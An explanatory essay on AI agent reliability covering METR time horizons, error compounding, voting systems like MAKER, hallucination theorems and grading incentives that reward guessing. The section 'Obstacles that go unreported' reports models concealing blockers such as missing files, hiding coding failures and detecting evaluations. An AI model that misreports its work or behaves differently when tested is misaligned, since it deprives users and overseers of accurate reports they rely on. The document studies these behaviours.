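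The objection about impossible tasks may be the most important for reliability. Most of METR's tasks have known solutions, but researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as a fix for a bug that isn't in the code or an experiment that needs data nobody has. If a tenth of the requests at a company have no solution, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a quarter have none, no agent can reach 80%, however short the tasks are. An 80% horizon measured on real work may therefore depend partly on the quality of the requests.

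METR and OpenAI also base their task times on different people. METR's figures come largely from skilled people who were new to the code, and on five of METR's own problems such people took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI's bands are estimates for its research work, which its staff presumably know well. If the same ratio applied there, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours would take one of METR's contractors 15 to 54 hours, and Naam's factor of 33 would fall to between 2 and 7. Five problems are too few to establish the ratio, but this difference in familiarity could explain more of the gap than any of the three objections.

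The rest may well reflect the messiness Naam describes. METR's written instructions contain what a person needs to know, but a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week, so an agent that follows the written request perfectly can still produce something the researcher didn't want. Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate how long an agent can work unsupervised in an ordinary job. His data are weaker evidence that reliability has stalled, because OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

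OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could have raised those rates even if the agents did not improve. If a team moved a fifth of its delegated work from serving software, where 25% of tasks succeed unaided, to monitoring, where 79% do, its average would rise by about 11 percentage points. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they would naturally give them more of it.

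The change could also have hidden some of the improvement. When an agent handles one kind of task well, people start to give it harder ones, even within the same band of estimated hours. Suppose an airline's agent used to get 90% of simple date changes right and now gets 98%, so the airline also lets it rebook trips with several connections, where it gets 80% right. If half of the requests are of the new kind, its overall success rate is 89%, slightly lower than before, although it has become much more reliable at date changes.

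## Whether errors compound over long tasks

Rebooking a trip with several connections takes more steps than changing a date, so an agent has more chances to make a mistake. LeCun's best-known argument against language models is that their errors accumulate as they write, until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. If he is right, improving the models would delay this failure but not prevent it.

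### LeCun's formula and its assumptions

Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability e. As with pass^k, the chances of success multiply, so for n steps,

chance of success = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of finishing without an error is 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance for a thousand steps to 37%, but the chance for ten thousand steps is only about 0.005%.

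In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of one another, and the model never repairs an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. A constant error rate isn't realistic either. In an itinerary, the second half of a street name is nearly certain once the model has written the first half, but the choice of hotel isn't.

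The assumption about repairs matters most. Fridman asked LeCun whether a model might correct itself, and Sawtell-Rickson tested this on a small Llama 3 model. Given the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", the model wrote "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead. On some other attempts, it went along with a false statement.

Miranda suggests a rival model with two states, in which the work is either on track or off track. At each step, work that is on track goes off with probability e, and work that is off track gets back on with probability r. If the work starts on track, the chance that it is on track after n steps is

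r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

Without repairs, r is zero and this reduces to LeCun's formula. With repairs, the second term shrinks towards zero and success levels off at r/(e + r). The table uses an error rate of 1%.

| Steps | No repairs | 1% chance of repair per step | 10% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

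An agent that is ten times as likely to fix an error as to make one would therefore have a 91% chance of being on track at the end of a task of almost any length. Reasoning models do write corrections, and a test suite or other verifier can detect when one is needed. Miranda concludes that it may be more useful to compare LLMs with and without a verifier, and proposes testing which formula better fits their performance, but hasn't reported any results.

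But some errors are permanent, such as paying for a non-refundable flight. If one error in ten is permanent, an agent with a 1% error rate makes a permanent error on 0.1% of steps, and its chance of avoiding them all halves about every 693 steps. LeCun's formula still holds for these errors, including when they are made by people or by the robots he proposes, whose world models also make errors that build up. People still finish long projects because they notice most of their mistakes in time to fix them.

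### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete at a success rate s is

horizon = ln(s) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
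| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a trivial gain on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. This is why Sinha and colleagues call diminishing returns an illusion. They are more optimistic than LeCun, although they use the same equation and simplifying assumptions. He stresses that any fixed error rate eventually ruins a long task, while they stress that the error rate keeps falling.

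They then tested whether accuracy per step really stays constant. Their task needs no planning and no outside knowledge:

1. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter English words.
2. In each turn, the researchers give the model one word.
3. The model looks up the number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without written reasoning, even the best, the open model Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99%, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones already knew everything the task required.

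### Errors that lead to more errors

Part of the reason is that the models became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell from turn to turn. This could be because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes.

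To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so length alone wasn't much of a problem for them. The same models did worse as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. We would expect this from a network trained to continue text plausibly, since a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

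LeCun's formula is too optimistic for such models, because one error raises the chance of the next. But the effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted their old reasoning after each turn, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped the models that answered directly, but this works only when the latest turn contains everything the model needs.

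Writing out steps also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without written steps, none of the models tested could handle more than about six words at once. With reasoning, and a required accuracy of at least 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 words and Gemini's about one in 540. These are models from 2025, and the task is unusually tidy. In real agents, early errors may do more harm to later work, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they say such judgements are subjective.

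### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the compounding formula to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), replacing steps with minutes of human working time. He assumed that an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms have a half-life because they decay at a constant hazard rate, and an agent's 50% time horizon would be its half-life in the same sense. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

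The horizon at any other success rate p then follows from the 50% horizon:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

A model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon is about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, like the best in METR's November results, the 99% horizon would be about 23 minutes. Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, because horizons were then doubling every seven months. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

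The table compares his prediction with METR's horizons for three models. The figures for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from a forum thread in *tdko's shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 26 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |

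The prediction is too high in all three cases. That consistency matters more than any single gap, since METR's uncertainty range for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. Ord had also noticed that people don't fail at a constant rate. METR's professionals had a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, so at a constant rate they would have succeeded on only about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

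Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^c)

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the overall scale and c is the shape. The hazard rate is constant if c is 1, falls as the task goes on if c is below 1, and rises if c is above 1. Hamilton found that c was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This result led Ord to drop the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

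A falling failure rate is worse for users who need high reliability, because for a given 50% horizon, more of the failures happen in short tasks. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 84 seconds, compared with 23 minutes if the failure rate were constant. But METR's usual curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, and Ord says it gives 99% horizons twenty times as long. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, partly because the tasks would have to be very short and a few broken ones could distort the result.

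### Whether agents settle into a task

A falling hazard rate can mean that an agent is less likely to fail once it gets past the difficult start of a task, but it can also appear when the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. Hamilton gives the first explanation for the human results, suggesting that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later.

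Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure every hour, and the other half carry a 50% risk. Among attempts still running, the average risk is 27.5% in the first hour, 20.5% in the second, and about 5% by the tenth, because hardly any attempts at the risky tasks last that long. Someone who sees only the averages would conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they work. The tasks in METR's suite do differ greatly in how likely agents are to fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

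In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that if a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is, a curve of METR's type can't show whether the hazard rate within each task is falling, constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no sign of a falling rate within tasks. The rate seemed to rise for some leading models, but that result disappeared in METR's newer data when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

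Even this analysis assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. The open reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted each chain in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 87% of 800 runs of the short version and 72% of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96.

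Much of the difference came from the prompt, which was longer for the longer task because it listed the numbers for every step. For Qwen3-8B, the prompt grew by 144 tokens, far fewer than most studies of long contexts add. So steps that a model can do may become harder simply because they belong to a longer task, which neither LeCun's formula nor Ord's half-life accounts for. The experiment tested two small models on one kind of exercise, and the size of the effect for leading models on office work is not yet known.

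### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about long tasks concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple repeating strategy solves it in 2^D − 1 moves for D disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

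In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose results Bubeck disputes, Apple researchers asked reasoning models to write out the moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. The researchers took this as a sign that the models only appeared to reason.

Compounding alone would produce much of this collapse. If a model got 99% of moves right and never corrected a mistake, it would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. A constant error rate per move therefore looks like a sudden breakdown when the success rate is plotted against the number of disks. The reported fall was steeper than this, which would fit the finding that accuracy per step drops as a task gets longer.

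Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models failed at execution, not at reasoning, because the models followed the right strategy for many moves before going wrong. Another reply, by Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, reinterprets the collapse as an "agentic gap". A model that can run code doesn't need to write out a thousand moves, because a short program can generate them. This is a good reason not to use an LLM for the puzzle, but it doesn't help with long tasks that nobody can turn into a program.

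Apple's critics have the better explanation of why the models failed, but the failure still matters. Most people would agree that a clerk who understands a procedure but loses track after a hundred steps can reason, yet they wouldn't give her a job with a thousand steps and no checks. The explanation does affect the remedy, because if the models understood the strategy and only lost track while carrying it out, giving them one move at a time should help.

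### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this with twenty disks. Their system, MAKER, makes every move in the same way:

1. A program sends the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model sees nothing else from earlier steps.
2. The model answers with the next move and the position that results from it.
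3. The program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It keeps asking for fresh answers until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It passes the winning position on to the next step.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap LLM without reasoning training. In earlier trials on single moves, the model's error rate hadn't risen noticeably with the number of disks. Meyerson and colleagues also found that small models without reasoning training could be about as accurate as more advanced reasoning models.

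The voting works because a small advantage on each vote becomes a huge one when the winner needs a clear lead. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, the votes are independent, and every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. The vote stops when one answer leads by four. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence in which the right answer wins. It has four more right votes than wrong ones instead of four fewer, which makes it 99 × 99 × 99 × 99 times as likely, or about 96 million times. In general, with accuracy p and a required lead of k,

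chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To complete the puzzle, the right answer has to win every vote. The table gives the results for 99% accuracy.

| Required lead | Chance of error on one move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
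| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

A lead of three votes was enough for MAKER because the model was right more than 99% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, that lead gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. With 99% accuracy and a lead of four, each move takes only slightly more than four votes on average, and a task a hundred times as long would need a lead just one vote larger for the same reliability.

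Voting works well only when the steps are small. If each call had to produce many moves, it would rarely get them all right, and two calls would rarely agree. By the formula Meyerson and colleagues derive, with 99% accuracy per move, giving each call 100 moves would nearly triple the total cost, and giving it 1,000 would multiply the cost by about 23,000.

Small steps also keep old mistakes and irrelevant text out of the context. Zhao saw a similar benefit without voting. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rates returned to about those of the short chain. The fresh start relied on a correct intermediate result, which MAKER gets by voting.

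MAKER's success supports the view that the models Apple tested failed at execution. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could have found the strategy, because the prompt contained it. Meyerson and colleagues mention that models usually suggest this strategy when not given one, but didn't test whether the system could complete the task using a strategy it had worked out itself.

### When splitting and voting fail

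Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on every move except one, where it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If voting on that move continues until one answer leads by four votes, the right answer has only a 16% chance of winning. The whole run then has a 16% chance of success too, and requiring a larger lead would lower that chance.

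MAKER had a mild version of this problem. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors. The researchers also suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't affect them all.

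*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions under which voting works well. Errors must be independent, each voter must be right more than half the time, and voters who are wrong must not converge on the same wrong answer. Under these conditions, a majority of five voters who each have a 5% error rate is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Patel and colleagues, who work for Lyzr, a company that builds agents, report that voting produced very large gains on three business tasks. They use different models as voters to make errors more varied. But different models tend to fail on the same METR tasks, so the real benefit is probably smaller than the five-voter calculation suggests.

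Voting also cannot replace step-by-step calculation, because taking more single-pass answers does not increase the number of sequential steps behind any of them. In the running-sum experiment, Sinha and colleagues took many direct answers from Gemma 3 12B in each turn, using as many tokens in total as written reasoning would have used, and chose the most common answer. This helped only slightly, and much less than written reasoning did.

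Many jobs are also hard to split. In the Tower of Hanoi, the positions of the twenty disks are enough to choose the next move, and only one move is right, so answers are easy to compare. Neither is true of the trip to Chicago. If one call chooses the hotel, another the flights and a third the restaurants, each choice can be sensible and win its vote easily, and the total can still come to $1,440. Someone has to notice that the choices depend on each other before dividing up the work. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models propose and vote on the divisions themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but they say it is an open question which tasks this won't work for.

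Dividing work among agents can also create new errors. Patel and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, which found that a single agent often did better than several agents using the same model. Some of the failures came from poor communication between agents or from conflicting goals. And if the agents receive a wrong plan, voting will make them follow it more faithfully. For example, if the first step of the plan misreads a customer's request for a Friday flight as a request for Thursday, five agents that follow the plan will all book the wrong day.

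## Whether confident error is unavoidable

An agent that books Thursday instead of Friday will usually report that the booking went through. If it had said it wasn't sure of the day, someone could have checked. Several theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, language models must sometimes state falsehoods. Many of those conditions no longer hold once a working system can look things up or decline to answer.

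### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model fitted closely to its training text must get some arbitrary facts wrong. They call a fact arbitrary when no rule in the training text reveals it. A stranger's birthday is an example, because nobody can work it out by reasoning.

The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about the same share of future mentions, one in five, will be of birthdays the text doesn't contain. A model that imitates the text must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess the date, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so nearly all of those statements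 will be false.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. This isn't the same as the calibration of stated confidence. Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

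where n is the number of documents. They imagine posts about who ate what for lunch, half of which appear only once. With a million posts, and a million possible false statements for every true one, the last two terms come to 0.03 and 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 49.3% of its statements about lunches. If its miscalibration were 30 points, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 19.3%.

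The bound assumes error-free training text and a model that writes without a prompt. Relaxing either assumption would probably add errors. The bound also assumes that no unseen statement is much more probable than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this last assumption, the bound becomes uninformative once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per fact.

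For birthdays, the simple bound is very weak because it subtracts 300/364, or about 82 percentage points. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a tighter version that covers prompts and allows "I don't know" as an answer. Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples, and 20% of them are the only example of their fact. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it must be wrong at least 18% of the time when questions come up as often as they do in the training data. The same theorem gives a calibrated method that is wrong at most 20.1% of the time, so the minimum can't be much higher than 18%.

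The 2025 paper also links writing true statements to recognising them. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones in an equal mix will also write false ones, and its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. If it mislabels 5% of the mix, at least about 10% of what it writes will be wrong, less small corrections for miscalibration and for the number of valid answers.

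This relationship also covers mistakes with other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found the single D. A scratchpad can therefore fix a model's counting error, but it can't supply a birthday that wasn't in its training data. A new architecture wouldn't help by itself either, because the proofs don't depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time. They would also apply to an energy-based model fitted to the same text.

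They do depend on calibration. A base model, which has had only the first stage of training, tends to be calibrated because that lowers its training loss. If it gave its more likely statements too much probability overall, lowering those probabilities would bring its predictions closer to the training text. Reinforcement learning has a different target. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that stage and less so afterwards.

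Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models". They describe a trivial exception, a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer what it can, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it doesn't imitate the training text.

The theorems also do not cover facts that appear many times or facts that follow from rules. Models are known to invent titles of academic articles, but Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for this, since most titles appear in several places. The failure must have another cause, perhaps that the network is too small to store all the titles.

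### A truth that no model can match

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue more broadly that every model a computer can run will hallucinate. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. To support their claim, they construct a set of correct answers that no model can learn.

The method is called diagonalisation. Suppose there were only three models and three yes-or-no questions:

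| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model C | no | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answer to question 1 is the opposite of model A's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is the opposite of model B's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The real proof does the same with an infinite list that includes every model at every stage of its training. A stronger version makes each correct answer differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

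The proof rules out a machine that is right about everything in every conceivable world. But its correct answers are constructed solely to contradict the models, while fare rules and birthdays don't depend on a model's output. A model could also be wrong infinitely often and still be right in practice. In principle, a huge lookup table could correctly answer every question of up to a thousand characters and fail only on longer ones. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) is a direct reply to the proof.

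The argument applies to classical planners as well as LLMs, so it doesn't favour another design. It also applies to people if a computer could in principle reproduce what a brain does.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions to their result. A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, though the proof applies again as soon as it answers a question outside its training data. Their main theorem also doesn't cover a system with an outside source of knowledge, because the proof assumes that the model learns the truth only from training examples. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an airline agent that looks up each fare, although the agent can still misread the fare.

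Their more practical warning is about tasks that need too much computation. There are more than a billion strings of 30 letters that use only A and B, and the number doubles with each extra letter. The time an LLM can spend grows much more slowly, so for long enough strings it can't produce the full list. A person couldn't either, but most people would say so instead of presenting a partial list as complete. The proof doesn't rule out a model that also says it can't finish.

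### Requests that leave something out

A customer may also ask for something without saying enough for anyone to get it right. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, defines a reliability ceiling for every task:

ceiling = uncertainty that the request removes / uncertainty before the request

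Uncertainty is measured in bits, and each bit of information halves the number of equally likely options. Suppose an airline has two flights on each of four days, and a customer is equally likely to want any of the eight, which is three bits of uncertainty. If she names the day, two flights remain, which is one bit. Her request has removed two of the three bits, so the ceiling is 2/3. This isn't a success rate, since an agent that guessed between the two flights would be right half the time.

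Asking "morning or evening?" raises the ceiling to 1, whereas increasing model size does not raise it at all. Majumdar divides what is missing into two parts. A question, a search or a medical test could supply the resolvable part. The subjective part has no fixed value, as when a customer asks for a poem that her mother will love. Arithmetic and fully specified programs have neither gap, so their ceiling is already 1.

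As evidence, Majumdar looked at benchmarks where the leading models' scores have bunched together. In mathematics they bunched near a perfect score, and in creative writing mostly well below the maximum. This pattern fits the theory, although writing scores also depend on graders who may disagree about quality.

A human travel agent has the same ceiling. The result therefore rules out perfect guessing, but gives no reason to think a model must be less reliable than a person with the same information. Nobody has to be confident either, because an agent can ask which flight the customer meant. Even when the ceiling is 1, existing models may not reach it.

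### Why models guess

If models can abstain, it is less obvious why they answer when they don't know. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues blame confident errors on the way developers grade models. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. A model that answers 700 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest scores 70%. A second model gives the same 700 correct answers but guesses at the other 300, with a 20% chance of being right each time. On average it scores 76% and ranks higher, despite giving about 240 false answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its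 rubric may still give a higher score to a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Reinforcement learning can reward guessing in the same way. Under GRPO, an admission of ignorance would score 0, the same as a wrong answer. If only one of 16 attempts is right, through a lucky guess, its adjusted score is about +3.9. The others get about −0.26, whether they gave a wrong answer or admitted ignorance. Training then makes the guess more likely.

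Human raters can also encourage confident errors. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs k points, then

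expected score = p − (1 − p) × k

An "I don't know" scores zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the cautious model in the example still has 700 points, while the guesser drops to 520. Some exams, such as India's JEE, already penalise wrong answers.

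A business can use its costs to set how confident an agent must be before it answers. If passing a question to a colleague costs an airline $5 and a wrong answer costs $200, the agent should answer only when it is more than 97.5% sure. An agent trained to pass a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers would answer far too often.

The arithmetic is sound, but we don't know how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues surveyed benchmarks to support their explanation, but they didn't run an experiment that trains the same model under two grading schemes. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when a search finds nothing. Abstaining also has a drawback, since a model that declines every difficult question makes few false statements but isn't much use.

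### How often current models are wrong, and whether they can tell

Hallucination rates vary too much between tasks for a single figure to mean much. On the TREK travel test, GPT-5.6 invented facts on about 5% of solvable tasks. The best models on Humanity's First Exam got 2–4% of answers wrong on one try, mostly because of perception errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports hallucination tests on cases that users had flagged. These cases are useful for comparing models, but they probably make errors look more common than they are in everyday use.

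An error rate should also be reported with an abstention rate, because the error rate alone doesn't show how far to trust the answers a model gives. If a model answers every question and gets 5% wrong, 95% of its answers are right. If it declines 80% of the questions and gets the same 5% of the total wrong, only 75% of its answers are right.

To abstain well, a model has to identify which of its answers are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues found recent models, especially Claude models, better calibrated than earlier ones, but good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. To measure discrimination, they asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, paired every success with every failure, and counted how often the success had the higher rating. An agent with seven successes and three failures has 21 such pairs, and random ratings would put the success higher in about half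 of them.

Recent models have generally become better at this on τ-bench's airline tasks, but not on GAIA's open-ended questions, where some of the newest are worse.

Whether a penalty for errors helps depends on discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Two agents might each get seven of ten bookings right if they attempted them all. The first always states 70% confidence, so it would decline all ten under a 75% threshold and attempt all ten under a 50% threshold, getting three wrong. The second states 90% confidence for the seven it would get right and 20% for the other three, so under either threshold it would make the seven bookings and decline the other three.

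The agents rated themselves after finishing the work, so their ratings are better evidence about which results to check than about which tasks an agent should refuse. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration improved because developers trained for it, and that developers have not yet made discrimination a target. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites more encouraging work showing that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers.

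### Obstacles that go unreported

Agents can also be misleading about their own work. Suppose an airline asks an agent to compare yesterday's bookings with a list of cancelled flights, and the list is missing. The agent may compare the bookings with an old list and report that everything is in order. None of the theorems implies that this is unavoidable, because the agent has already seen that the list is missing.

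In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem titled "Blocker Deception".

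*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by The New Stack that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but does not say what Astra was compared with. A doubling from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 20% to 40%. The rate in ordinary use could also differ from the rate in tests, because Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

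OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. If a few sentences in a prompt can do that, the models can probably recognise and describe many of these obstacles but don't always do so by default. This fits the view that training rewards the appearance of finished work. A company running the same model in its own software may therefore have to write such instructions itself and check that the agent follows them.

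## Whether models can check their own work

The agent that compared bookings with an old list of cancelled flights could have caught its mistake by reading the date on the list. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 works. If a system recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them, it can keep trying until it has one.

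### How much a checker helps

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of attempts, and a verifier checks each attempt, rejecting 20% of the right answers and accepting 10% of the wrong ones. Of 100 attempts, 30 are right, and the verifier accepts 24 of those. The other 70 are wrong, and it accepts 7. So 24 of the 31 accepted answers are right, or 77%.

When the verifier rejects an attempt, the model tries again. The table shows what the user ends up with.

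| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 7% | 69% |
| 3 | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| 5 | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| No limit | 77% | 23% | 0% |

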